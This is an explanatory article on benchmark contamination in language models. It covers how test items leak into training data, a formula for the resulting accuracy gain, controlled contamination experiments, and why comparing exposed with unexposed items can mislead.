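# How to Read Benchmark Accuracy When Test Items May Have Been in the Training Data

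## What is benchmark contamination, and what does an accuracy score measure?

Benchmark contamination occurs when an AI model's training data includes items from a benchmark (a standard test for such models) or close equivalents of those items. Researchers worry about it mostly in large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which learn from enormous collections of text. Much of that text comes from the public web, where many benchmarks are also posted, often with their answers, so a model may have been trained on a question before being tested on it.

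A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with agreed answers, and each problem is an item. Researchers put every item to the model, mark the answers, and report accuracy, the percentage of items the model got right. This figure depends heavily on the items, so it describes the model's performance on that particular set. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 96.2% on MATH (competition problems), 78.1% on the 2025 problems of AIME (an American invitational contest for school students), and 30.9% on PopQA (short factual questions).

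### How test items get into training data

Developers train a model in stages, and test items can enter at any of them. The Olmo models are a useful example because the Olmo team released the data for every stage. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across as many as 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from crawled documents. A shorter "midtraining" stage adds 100 billion tokens of selected material, heavy on code, mathematics and question answering, and a further 50 or 100 billion tokens teach the model to handle long documents. Post-training follows, using several methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked answers. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, such as a correct result.

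Most commercial developers disclose much less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models as training sources, followed by post-training and fine-tuning. It also gives a training cutoff of June 2026, the date after which nothing published entered the model's training data. A problem that first appeared in July 2026 cannot be in that data, but one from 2015 might be. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) points out that outsiders have to take the cutoff date on trust.

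The later stages are small next to pretraining, but developers concentrate problems that look like test items there. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's data and found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, word for word in a reinforcement learning dataset. The Olmo team, which reports ZebraLogic scores, had filtered its data for test items. It has since fixed the error.

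Contamination describes the data as a whole, while exposure describes how often, and in what form, the model saw a single item in training. Exposure can differ greatly between items in the same benchmark, since one may appear on a single page and another on hundreds. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, ask whether one verbatim appearance among 1.4 trillion tokens gives a model an unfair advantage, and they treat this as something to measure before calling the item contaminated.

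### The forms contamination takes

For example, a benchmark could include this invented item: "How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 but not by 5?" The answer is 27, because 33 numbers in that range are multiples of 3 and 6 of those are also multiples of 5. Training data could contain the item in any of these forms.

| Form | Text in the training data |
|---|---|
| Verbatim question with answer | "How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 but not by 5? Answer: 27." |
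| Question alone | "How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 but not by 5?", on a practice sheet without solutions |
| Reworded equivalent | "A corridor has lockers numbered 1 to 100. Ana paints each locker whose number is a multiple of 3. Ben then strips the paint from each multiple of 5. How many stay painted? 33 − 6 = 27." |

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks drawn from public code repositories, provides a real example of the verbatim form. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes asking several models to recite tasks from memory. Given only a task's identifier, Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the task description and of the original programmer's fix, including the line numbers.

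Benchmark questions seem to leak more often with their answers than without them. Li, Guerin and Lin (2023), in *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, searched the web for items from six multiple-choice benchmarks and checked whether the matching pages were in Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much pretraining text. They matched 6,310 items. The answer appeared alongside the question for 5,461 of these, and only the question appeared for the other 849. Their search strings included the correct answer, which may have biased the count toward pages with answers. A page's presence in the archive makes it likely but not certain that a given model trained on it.

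Reworded equivalents are the hardest form of contamination to find. Spiesberger and colleagues call training on them soft contamination. They count a training text as an equivalent if it poses the same task, poses a more general task that covers it, or supplies the key insight. For example, one item in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. Olmo 3's midtraining data contained a function that does this, but it uses recursion where the benchmark's solution uses a loop, and the two share hardly a line. To find equivalents, the researchers converted texts into lists of numbers that are close together when the texts' meanings are close, retrieved the training texts nearest each item, and had a language model judge each pair. They found at least one equivalent for every MBPP item and for 75.9% of items from CodeForces, a programming contest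 site.

Both percentages could include false matches. The judge compared each item with a hundred or more candidates, so even a low false-positive rate could give an item a match it shouldn't have. On a hand-labelled sample, the judge wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of non-duplicates, and the researchers used a stronger model to remove more false matches from the flagged pairs. The percentages could also be too low, because the judge missed many genuine equivalents and the search covered only 1% of the pretraining data. The MBPP result may partly reflect how common its exercises are, since many people who have never heard of the benchmark have written code to flatten a list.

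Developers try to remove test items before training, which is called decontamination. They usually look for long stretches of identical text. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic dropped documents that shared more than 40% of their 20-token sequences with a benchmark, along with any that contained a "canary string", a distinctive marker that benchmark makers embed so that developers can find and exclude the material. A text-matching filter would miss the locker problem above, which shares no long run of words with the original. When Spiesberger and colleagues ran published filters over the equivalents they had found, the best single filter removed 6.5% of them.

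Anthropic found the same weakness in its own data. One AIME problem asks for the sum of the numerator and denominator of a probability written as a fraction in lowest terms. Claude Opus 4.5 mistakenly calculated the probability as 27,903/32,768, then wrote that the two numbers add up to 237. They add up to 60,671, but 237 is the correct answer to the problem because the true fraction is 109/128. Anthropic took this as a sign of memorisation, investigated, and found that reworded AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers had all passed through its filters.

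The field has no unified definition of contamination, according to *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025). One of the broadest definitions, in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024), covers any leaked information that signals the right answer to even one test example. *Benchmark Data Contamination of Large Language Models* (2024) includes the distribution of answers and outside reviews of the benchmark, so a model that had learned only that most answers to a true-or-false test are "false" would count as contaminated.

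The definition at the top of this section is narrower. Angulo and colleagues propose deciding whether an item itself has leaked by asking whether keeping the benchmark secret would have prevented the exposure. Secrecy would have prevented exposure to a paraphrase or translation of the item, but not to a locker problem that a teacher wrote independently, which they would class with patterns that training data happens to over-represent. Our definition counts a close equivalent as contamination whoever wrote it, because the author's intentions matter little to a reader of scores. It excludes anything that is neither the item nor a close equivalent, such as a source document from which someone later wrote the item, or an answer key that a model with web access finds during the test.

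### Observed accuracy, clean accuracy and capability

Observed accuracy is the accuracy that researchers measure and publish. Clean accuracy, written *a*, is the accuracy the same model would have on the same items if they had not been in its training data. The contamination gain is observed accuracy minus clean accuracy. If a model scores 60% and would have scored 52% without exposure to the items, the gain is 8 percentage points. The gain can also be zero or negative.

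Researchers can't measure clean accuracy on a finished model, because it describes a training run that never took place, so they use substitutes. Singh and colleagues use estimated performance gain, which is accuracy on the whole benchmark minus accuracy on the items that don't share substantial text with the training data. This requires no new training, but it compares accuracy on different sets of items, whereas contamination gain compares accuracy on the same items. If the overlapping items were easier to begin with, the estimate will be positive even when exposure had no effect.

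Sometimes there is no good substitute for contaminated test items. While preparing the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a large fraction of the images from MMMU-Pro, a benchmark built from exam and textbook material, in the training data. It wanted to test the model on altered questions of equal difficulty, but few items could be altered this way, so it left the score out.

People use a benchmark to estimate the wider capability they care about, such as skill at mathematics or at repairing software. Angulo and colleagues compare two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through it and the other after seeing the answer key. Their observed accuracies are equal, but their capabilities may be very different.

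Even without contamination, accuracy can also mismeasure a capability because the tasks or their grading are faulty. On the airline part of τ²-bench, a simulation of customer service work, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70.1%. After Anthropic corrected errors in the tasks' set-up and grading, the same model scored 87.8%. OpenAI had engineers audit 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently, and they found material flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the automatic tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentions, so a programmer could repair the software correctly and still fail.

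A model that has memorized the original fix supplies the hidden name and passes these flawed items, so exposure can raise observed accuracy on exactly the items where clean accuracy understates capability. OpenAI first suspected contamination in its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers had judged almost impossible.

### Two scores, 85% and 45%

Later sections return to the following invented example. A model scores 85% on mathematics problems from a famous competition that students everywhere use for practice, and 45% on problems from an older, little-known competition. Both figures are observed accuracies. The reader has not seen the training data and does not know the clean accuracy on either set, as is usual for someone outside the company that built the model.

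People draw quite different conclusions from such a gap.

Some conclude that the score on the famous source is inflated. They reason that its problems and solutions are all over the web, so the model must have trained on many of them, and part of the 85% comes from memory. On this view, the model's real accuracy is nearer 45%.

Some conclude that the obscure source is clean because few people ever copied out its problems and a model that remembered the answers would probably score higher than 45%. They therefore take 45% as the clean accuracy.

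The model did worse on the older source, even though that source had had more years to leak into training data. Some conclude that contamination cannot matter here at all, since leaked problems should have raised the model's score on the older source.

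## Why would contamination be expected to raise accuracy?

If a model's pretraining data contains a benchmark question followed by its answer, training makes the model more likely to give that answer when the question appears in a test. The model can then produce the answer without solving the problem. It may also remember only part of the solution. For example, a model that has seen the divisibility problem from the previous section might remember to subtract the multiples of 15 but still have to do the arithmetic.

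Some models have memorized the question itself. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of the text of each problem in MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, and let them continue from there. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and reached the right answer for 53.6%. The figures for Meta's Llama3.1-8B, which is about the same size, were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of problems from LiveMathBench, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

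These results are better evidence that Qwen remembered the questions than that it remembered the answers. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", another Qwen model supplied the rest of the problem (whether 2^24 is a perfect nth power), then wrote out a full solution and got the correct answer, 7. A model that can complete a question may still work out the answer itself. The test can also wrongly suggest memorization, because the end of a problem is sometimes easy to guess. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) found that models given 80% of the text reproduced the rest exactly for 6.2% of the 2026 AIME problems, which none of them could have seen. It still found a signal specific to Qwen2.5 after allowing for such guesses.

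### A formula for the gain

A simple model of the effect splits a benchmark's items into two groups. On a fraction *c* of the items (the recalled share), the model draws on a memory of the item and gets a fraction *h* right (the recall accuracy). On the remaining 1 − *c*, it has to work as if it had never seen the item, and gets a fraction *a* right (the clean accuracy). Observed accuracy, *A*, is the average of the two groups weighted by their size:

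A = (1 − c)a + c·h

Subtracting clean accuracy gives the contamination gain:

A − a = (1 − c)a + c·h − a = c·h − c·a = c(h − a)

If the model recalls any items, the gain is positive exactly when *h* is greater than *a*, meaning that memory is more reliable than the model's own work. If the two are equally reliable, the gain is zero. If memory is less reliable, the score falls, and the next section covers that case.

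Suppose a model recalls 40% of the items and gets 95% of those right, so *c* = 0.4 and *h* = 0.95. The gain then depends on how hard the items are for that model:

| Clean accuracy (a) | Observed accuracy (A) | Contamination gain |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 56% | 26 points |
| 50% | 68% | 18 points |
| 70% | 80% | 10 points |
| 90% | 92% | 2 points |

In a benchmark of 100 items, the model recalls 40 and gets 38 of those right. If the items are hard and its clean accuracy is 30%, it would have solved 12 of the 40 unaided, so memory adds 26 correct answers. If its clean accuracy is 90%, it would have solved 36 of them anyway, and memory adds 2. Contamination therefore makes benchmarks look closer in difficulty than they are. The hardest and easiest rows of the table are 60 points apart in clean accuracy but only 36 points apart in observed accuracy.

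The formula assumes that the recalled items are as difficult as the rest. If they aren't, the *a* in c(h − a) should be the model's clean accuracy on the recalled items alone. For example, if overall clean accuracy is 30%, but the recalled items are easier and the model would have got 60% of them right anyway, the gain is 14 points rather than 26.

The formula also shows that a reader can't work out clean accuracy from the observed score alone. In the invented example, the model scored 85% on the famous competition. With a recall accuracy of 95%, it would get that score if it recalled 80% of the problems and had a clean accuracy of 45%, if it recalled 40% and had a clean accuracy of about 78%, or if it recalled none and had a clean accuracy of 85%.

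### Adding contamination on purpose

To measure how much exposure changes a score, researchers need results on the same items with and without exposure. Comparing two existing benchmarks doesn't provide that. Divyansh Singh (2026; not the Singh of the previous section) points out in *LeakScale* that the items a model has seen may also differ from unseen items in difficulty, format, popularity or related training material. Any of these differences could explain the 40-point gap between the famous and obscure competitions. Researchers can hold them constant when they choose which items go into the training data.

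Singh's own experiment used 2,048 small programming and database tasks, each with four possible answers. A private registry determined which answer was correct, so models could not find it by reasoning. Singh trained two versions of each model on the answers to different halves of the tasks, so that for every task one version had seen the answer and the other hadn't. Versions that hadn't seen the answer scored about 25%, the rate expected from guessing. Seeing the answer added 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the kind of task, and all of that gain came from memory.

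Three larger experiments used real benchmarks.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained models from scratch on web text mixed with copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. The models had between 34 million and 344 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the data held from 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set. The researchers trained a separate model for each combination of model size and number of copies they tested. Each copy replaced an equal amount of ordinary text, so models of a given size always trained on the same number of tokens.

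With 10 or fewer copies of the test set, accuracy stayed close to that of the uncontaminated models, which could solve almost nothing. At around 100 copies it jumped to its maximum. The models were memorising well before that, though. With even one copy, most of them could predict the test set's text better than the researchers estimated a clean model could with unlimited training. Writing out a whole solution correctly took many more copies.

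The models had memorised wording and learned no mathematics. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell back to roughly zero at every dose they checked. Rewording does not always remove the benefit, though. In experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues, training on reworded equivalents raised accuracy on one benchmark by up to 22 points.

Long solutions were harder to recall than short ones. A model writes a solution one token at a time, and one wrong token can make the rest depart from the memorised text. With 316 copies in the data, the researchers raised the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of each token more random, from 0 to 1. The largest model lost about 45% of its accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens, and nearly all of it on solutions of 400 tokens. The formula's prediction that the gain is largest on hard items holds only if *c*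 and *h* stay the same. Hard problems leave more room for a gain, but if they also have longer solutions, the model may recall fewer of them correctly.

In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025), Sun, Wang and colleagues contaminated finished models instead. They ran three detection tests on each of 14 models and discarded the four that showed signs of existing contamination, leaving ten with between 3 billion and 34 billion parameters. They measured each model on five benchmarks, fine-tuned it on a benchmark's own test items, and measured it again. In a mild version, they mixed three copies of the benchmark with 20,000 unrelated examples and trained on the mixture once. In an intensive version, they trained on the benchmark alone three times.

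Accuracy rose in all 100 combinations of model, benchmark and version, by anywhere from 0.8 to 92.9 points. These are the averages across the ten models:

| Benchmark | Subject | Mild | Intensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Grade-school science | +5 points | +11 points |
| MMLU | General knowledge | +7 points | +9 points |
| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics | +12 points | +18 points |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness of answers | +18 points | +30 points |
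| RepliQA | Invented people and places | +26 points | +38 points |

RepliQA has the largest gains, as expected from the formula, because its questions are about fictional people and a model that hasn't seen the answers can hardly know them. Yi-1.5-34B gained 92.9 points on it, so its clean accuracy can't have been above 7.1%. The same model gained only 8.2 points on ARC-Challenge. Low clean accuracy leaves room for a gain but doesn't guarantee one. Falcon3-10B gained just 1.9 points on RepliQA after the intensive version, apparently because the training left it with almost no usable memory of the answers.

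Contamination also made some models fail problems they used to get right. After mild contamination, Vicuna-7B solved only 77.7% of the GSM8K problems it had solved before, but it solved enough new ones that its accuracy rose by 37.1 points. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a smaller fine-tuning experiment with an average gain of 10.8 points over six benchmarks.

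In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025), Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues studied machine translation with models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, much larger than those in the MATH study. They first searched their training data for the test sentences and dropped the roughly 10% they found from the test. They then trained a clean baseline on 325 billion tokens. For each contaminated version, they took a copy of the baseline saved partway through training and continued training it with test sentences mixed in. The contamination was the only intended difference between each version and the baseline.

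BLEU measures, on a scale of 0 to 100, how closely a translation's wording matches a reference translation. When the training data held each source sentence together with its translation, scores rose by up to about 9 BLEU points in a model with 1 billion parameters and 30 in one with 8 billion. On average, the larger model gained 2.5 times as much as the smaller one. Adding only the source sentences, or only the translations, had smaller and less consistent effects.

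Translated sentence pairs are also good training material, so some of this improvement could have been real skill. To check, the researchers tested the same models on sentences they had kept out of the training data, taken from the following year's translation contest. Gains on the contaminated sentences were up to 26 BLEU points larger than gains on the clean ones, so most of the largest gains did not carry over to new sentences.

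### Model size and number of copies

Larger models seem to need fewer copies to remember an item. The most detailed figures come from Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, who trained models from scratch on data seeded with questions from seven question-answering benchmarks. They kept 10,000 questions out of the data and inserted the others at random positions, with different groups appearing a different number of times. The table gives accuracy on each group:

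| Parameters | Not in data | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

The formula gives a rough estimate of the recalled share from these scores, if we assume that the models recalled every question they had seen 144 times, so that the last column is the recall accuracy, and that recall accuracy was the same at lower doses. With four copies, the smallest model would have recalled about 11% of the questions and the largest about 36%. With twelve copies, the estimates are 27% and 70%. The largest model recalled more even though it trained on about 13 times as much text, which diluted the copies.

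At 144 copies the order reverses, and the smallest model gains 54 points while the largest gains 43. Both score about 96%, but the largest model had less to gain because it would have got more questions right without contamination. So a bigger model can gain more than a smaller one from light contamination but less from heavy contamination.

A replication in *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also found that gains grow with the number of copies. The paper attributed one result to differences between the groups of questions rather than to contamination. Giving different questions different doses leaves room for such differences. Schaeffer and colleagues avoided this problem by training a new model for each dose, which is why their models are so small.

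Sun and colleagues' results show no such clear pattern with size. The two largest models, Qwen2.5-32B and Yi-1.5-34B, gained 34.0 and 83.1 points on RepliQA from the mild version, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gained 53.8. These models come from different companies and differ in much more than size, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size as comparing otherwise identical models can.

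### How far the results carry over

These experiments show that contamination can raise accuracy a lot, but they are a poor guide to how much it has raised any particular published score. One reason is how much of the training data the test items made up. By Schaeffer and colleagues' token counts, 100 copies of the MATH test set make up about 2% of their largest model's training tokens and about a fifth of their smallest model's. Few real benchmarks would take up that much of a developer's pretraining data.

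A small amount of contamination can also raise accuracy, especially when the model only has to choose between given answers. In the experiment by Bordt and colleagues, four copies of the test questions raised a 774-million-parameter model's accuracy by 15 points. Four copies of 10,000 questions would make up about 0.01% of that model's training data. But the effect fades as a model trains on more new text, and developers often train for far longer, relative to a model's size, than these researchers did.

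The timing is also unrealistic in some of the studies. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned their models on test items and then tested them immediately, with no further training during which the models could forget the items. Kocyigit and colleagues observed this forgetting. In one run, early contamination pushed the 8-billion-parameter model to a peak of about 70 BLEU points, which fell to about 40 over the next 100,000 training steps. The gain at the end of training was largest when contamination was spread evenly throughout, which is probably closer to what happens when developers shuffle web text before training.

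However, most of these models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the trend in the controlled studies suggests that a larger model would gain more from the same few copies. Kocyigit and colleagues warn that this trend may not continue above 8 billion parameters. They also trained with only one random starting point and one ordering of the data, so they couldn't measure how much the results would vary between runs.

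The size of the gain depends most on the starting accuracy. Schaeffer and colleagues' models could solve almost no MATH problems unaided, so nearly every remembered solution added another correct answer. A model that would solve 90% of a benchmark without having seen it can gain at most 10 percentage points, however many copies of the benchmark are in its training data.

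## When does contamination leave accuracy unchanged or lower it?

The contamination gain from the previous section, c(h − a), is positive only if the model recalls some of the items and its memory is more reliable than its own work. Someone who expects contaminated items to score higher is therefore assuming all of the following:

| Assumption | How it can fail | Likely effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
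| The answer appeared with the question | The model saw only the question | Little or none |
| The model saw the item often enough to retain it | It never learned the item, or forgot it later in training | Little or none |
| The model is large enough to memorise the item | A small model keeps no usable memory of it | Little or none |
| The model would otherwise have got some of the items wrong | It was already close to 100% | Little or none |
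| The answer in the training text was correct | The model remembers a wrong answer | Lower |
| The test item is the one the model remembers | The model answers a different question | Lower |

### Exposure without a gain

Web pages sometimes include a question without its answer. Li and colleagues matched benchmark questions to pages in Common Crawl and scored models separately on these question-only items. Meta's Llama 2 70B got 71.6% of MMLU questions right when a matching page included the answer, 68.8% when there was no matching page, and 56.7% when the page had only the question. The question-only items were probably harder to begin with, since seeing a question in training is unlikely to make a model 12 points worse at answering it. On the science questions of ARC, the same model did better on question-only items than on unmatched ones, but there were at most 53 question-only items.

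A model may retain little of a test item it saw in training, even with the answer attached. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models that differed only in some added training text, which included benchmark items. They randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. In models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on PopQA, HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible ending to a passage) and PIQA (everyday physical know-how). As in the previous section's experiments, larger models needed fewer copies, and training on more text weakened the effect. When the researchers added the items only during the first quarter of training, the finished model did not remember them.

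An accuracy gain from contamination can also disappear and later return. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) took four small pretrained models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families and trained them on another 25 billion tokens. For one version of each model, they mixed five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets into the first 2 billion of those tokens. Accuracy jumped when the models saw the test items and then fell, and by the end of this training the contaminated models had no consistent lead over the clean ones. After both versions went through post-training that contained no test items, the contaminated models led by about 2 to 4 points in nearly every comparison.

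Testing only the pretrained models would have suggested that the leak had no effect. The contaminated models' leads after reinforcement learning are small, though, and the error bars leave out chance variation between training runs. These models also led on related benchmarks that had not leaked, so part of the lead may be real skill.

The fourth assumption is that accuracy has room to rise. Singh and colleagues found that larger Llama 1 models seemed to gain less from contamination than smaller ones on HellaSwag, PIQA and TriviaQA. They suspect that the larger models already scored so well that remembering test items could add little.

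### Memories that lower the score

If a forum post gives the answer to the earlier divisibility problem as 28, a model trained on that post may repeat the mistake when it would otherwise have worked out 27. The controlled experiments in the previous section used the benchmarks' own answers, so they can't measure how often this happens. But if the benchmark's answer key is wrong, memorising it earns the point, much as remembering the original fix does on the flawed SWE-bench Verified tasks.

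A correct memory can also lower accuracy if the test item has changed. "How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 but not by 4?" looks almost the same as the original problem, but the answer is 25. A model that repeats the answer to the original will say 27. If such memories mislead a model on 30% of a benchmark, it might get only 20% of those items right. If it would have got 70% of them right without the memories, its score is 15 percentage points lower.

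The best evidence that contamination can lower accuracy comes from the Hubble models. WinoGrande is a benchmark of sentences with a blank and two candidate words, and many of the sentences come in near-identical pairs with opposite answers. An invented example is "The coat didn't fit in the bag because the ___ was too big" and the same sentence ending in "too small". Models that had trained on one sentence of a pair did worse on the other than on sentences they had never seen.

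The researchers also inserted some WinoGrande items as multiple-choice questions, then tested the models on the same items in fill-in-the-blank form. Accuracy fell as the number of copies rose. Since the number of copies was random, differences in item difficulty can't easily explain the fall.

Reworded equivalents of test questions raised accuracy by up to 22 points in one experiment, as the previous section mentioned, but a Hubble model trained on paraphrases of MMLU questions could not answer the original questions.

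In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for harmful memorization in the model's written reasoning. They tested OLMo 2 13B on usual and unusual versions of four kinds of task, including GSM8K problems. The unusual GSM8K problems had larger numbers, decimals, or numbers written in base 2. Accuracy fell from 82.0% on the usual GSM8K problems to 25.6% on the unusual ones.

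For each token the model wrote, the researchers checked whether the model's 20 most likely candidates were ranked in line with how often each occurs alongside the same context in the pretraining data. A strong match gave the token a high memorisation score. In one case the model had to count how often "pitanga" appeared in a list of fruit. It wrongly wrote "appearing 5 times", and "appearing 5" is a common phrase in the pretraining data.

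Correct reasoning steps had higher memorisation scores than wrong ones on the usual tasks, but lower scores on the unusual tasks. This fits the idea that models fall back on familiar patterns that no longer apply. But the score measures how closely the model follows common word sequences, so a high score doesn't mean that it remembered a particular test item. The unusual problems were also harder in their own right, so contamination can't explain the whole fall in accuracy.

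### What developers found in their own training data

Most early estimates of contamination's effect on real models were small. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), flagged 29% of PIQA items as contaminated, and accuracy on the remaining items was 3 points lower. Some of the paper's matches were spurious. One task asked the model to remove stray symbols from words, but the search for overlaps ignored those symbols and so matched ordinary text. *Llama 2* (2023) found signs of a boost only on HellaSwag and the humanities part of MMLU.

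Meta's report on its next generation of models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), covered more benchmarks. Meta counted an item as contaminated if a large enough share of its tokens fell within eight-token sequences that also occurred in the pretraining data. It then calculated the estimated performance gain, which compares the whole benchmark with its unflagged items. These are some of the results, with gains in percentage points:

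| Benchmark | Items flagged | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 85% | 14.8 | 14.8 | 14.3 |
| PIQA | 55% | 8.5 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| Natural Questions | 52% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K | 41% | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| WorldSense | 73% | −3.1 | −0.4 | 3.9 |

PIQA and Natural Questions (factual questions) had about the same share of flagged items, but the estimated gain was at least five times as large on PIQA. The share of flagged items is therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect. The gain on Natural Questions was small even though Meta chose the cut-off for each benchmark that produced the largest significant gain.

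The scoring method may account for some of the difference. On HellaSwag and PIQA, researchers usually treat the model's answer as the option whose text it assigns the highest probability. Singh and colleagues suggest that fragments of the right option, scattered across unrelated web pages, could raise its probability even if the model never saw the question. They have only preliminary evidence for this.

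The estimates for WorldSense are uncertain. Its items use templates, and a phrase like "is to the left of the red ball" can match training text unrelated to the benchmark. The estimated gain is negative for the smallest model and positive for the largest, but both signs could easily be due to chance or differences between the two groups of items. The negative estimate is therefore weak evidence that contamination lowered the smallest model's accuracy.

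In 2024, Singh and colleagues argued that earlier reports had understated the effect of contamination because they used poor matching methods. Singh and colleagues preferred to count only the longest stretch of matching text in each item. Using the best method for each benchmark, they estimated that contamination had added 18 points to the largest Llama 1 model's score on HumanEval, a coding benchmark.

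Singh and colleagues also found a lot of overlap but no significant gain in the open Pythia models, which they tested at sizes from 1.4 to 12 billion parameters. With the loosest matching rule, up to about 90% of the items in MATH, GSM8K and MBPP overlapped with Pythia's training data. The larger Llama 1 models did gain on these benchmarks. Pythia models had room to improve on at least GSM8K, where they score below 5%. Either most of the matches were stock phrases, or the models were too weak to use real ones. The study's method treats matches that bring no gain as false, so it can't tell these explanations apart.

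A matching web page also matters only if the model trained on it. On C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, Li and colleagues found that Yi 6B, a multilingual model, scored 14 points higher on questions whose matching page included the answer than on questions with no matching page. Mistral 7B, which they class as an English model, scored 1 point lower on the matched questions than on the unmatched ones.

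### Comparing contaminated items with clean ones

All of these estimates compare accuracy on different items, and the exposed items may be easier or harder than the rest. Suppose a model gets 80% of the exposed items right from memory, and would have got 70% of them right without it. It gets 50% of the unexposed items right. The apparent effect of contamination is 30 points, but the true effect is only 10:

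80 − 50 = (80 − 70) + (70 − 50)

The other 20 points arise because the exposed items were easier. Estimated performance gain has the same problem. If 40% of the items are exposed, the model scores 62% on the whole benchmark, for an estimated gain of 62 − 50 = 12 points. Its clean accuracy on the whole benchmark is 58%, so the true gain is 4 points.

The bias can also hide a real gain. If a model gets 55% of the exposed items right but would have gotten only 40% right without memory of them, contamination raised its accuracy on those items by 15 points. But if it gets 60% of the unexposed items right, comparing the two groups makes contamination seem to have lowered accuracy by 5 points.

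*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy items are more likely than hard ones to appear word for word in training data, because specialists write the hard items in controlled settings and those items circulate less. If that is right, comparisons between exposed and unexposed subsets will usually exaggerate the effect of contamination. But the MMLU questions that appeared without answers seem to have been harder than average, so we can't assume that exposed items are always easier.

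Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, measured the size of this bias using the Hubble models. Each contaminated model has a twin that never trained on the added items, so the twin's accuracy shows what the score would have been without contamination. The researchers put together simulated MMLU tests of 500 questions, 30% of which the contaminated model had seen 64 or 256 times. They compared the raw score with the score left after removing suspected items by Singh and colleagues' method. The table shows the typical error of each, in points:

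| Contaminated questions | Error of the raw score | Error after removing suspected items |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| Easy | 0.5 | 14.8 |
| Medium | 10.3 | 3.6 |
| Hard | 29.2 | 15.3 |

Removing the suspected items worked well when contamination was unrelated to difficulty. When the contaminated questions were easy, the model would have got nearly all of them right anyway, so the raw score was almost what it would have been without contamination. Removing those questions left a harder test and made the estimate much worse.

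When the contaminated questions were hard, memorization turned almost every wrong answer on them into a right one. With 30% of the questions contaminated, memorization could add at most 30 points, and the raw score was 29.2 points too high. Removing the contaminated questions helped, but the remaining test was too easy.

The researchers also tried to predict, from another model's answers, how the contaminated model would have done on each question without exposure. Combining these predictions with an estimate of which questions the contaminated model had memorised cut the error to 2.0 points for medium questions, but the error was still 11.2 points for easy questions and 15.4 for hard ones.

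Some methods look for signs of familiarity inside the model instead of comparing scores, but they have the same problem. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) studied detectors that use a model's internal activity to distinguish exposed from unexposed items. If the two sets differ even slightly in difficulty, such a detector may be measuring how likely the model is to answer correctly, not familiarity. Braun therefore requires two sets so similar that someone who saw only an item's text could guess its set no better than chance. Most benchmarks have no comparison set that meets this standard.

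### What to check before relying on the direction

A higher score on exposed items is evidence of a contamination gain only if those items would otherwise have been about as hard for the model as the unexposed ones. If that is unknown, a difference in difficulty could explain the entire gap.

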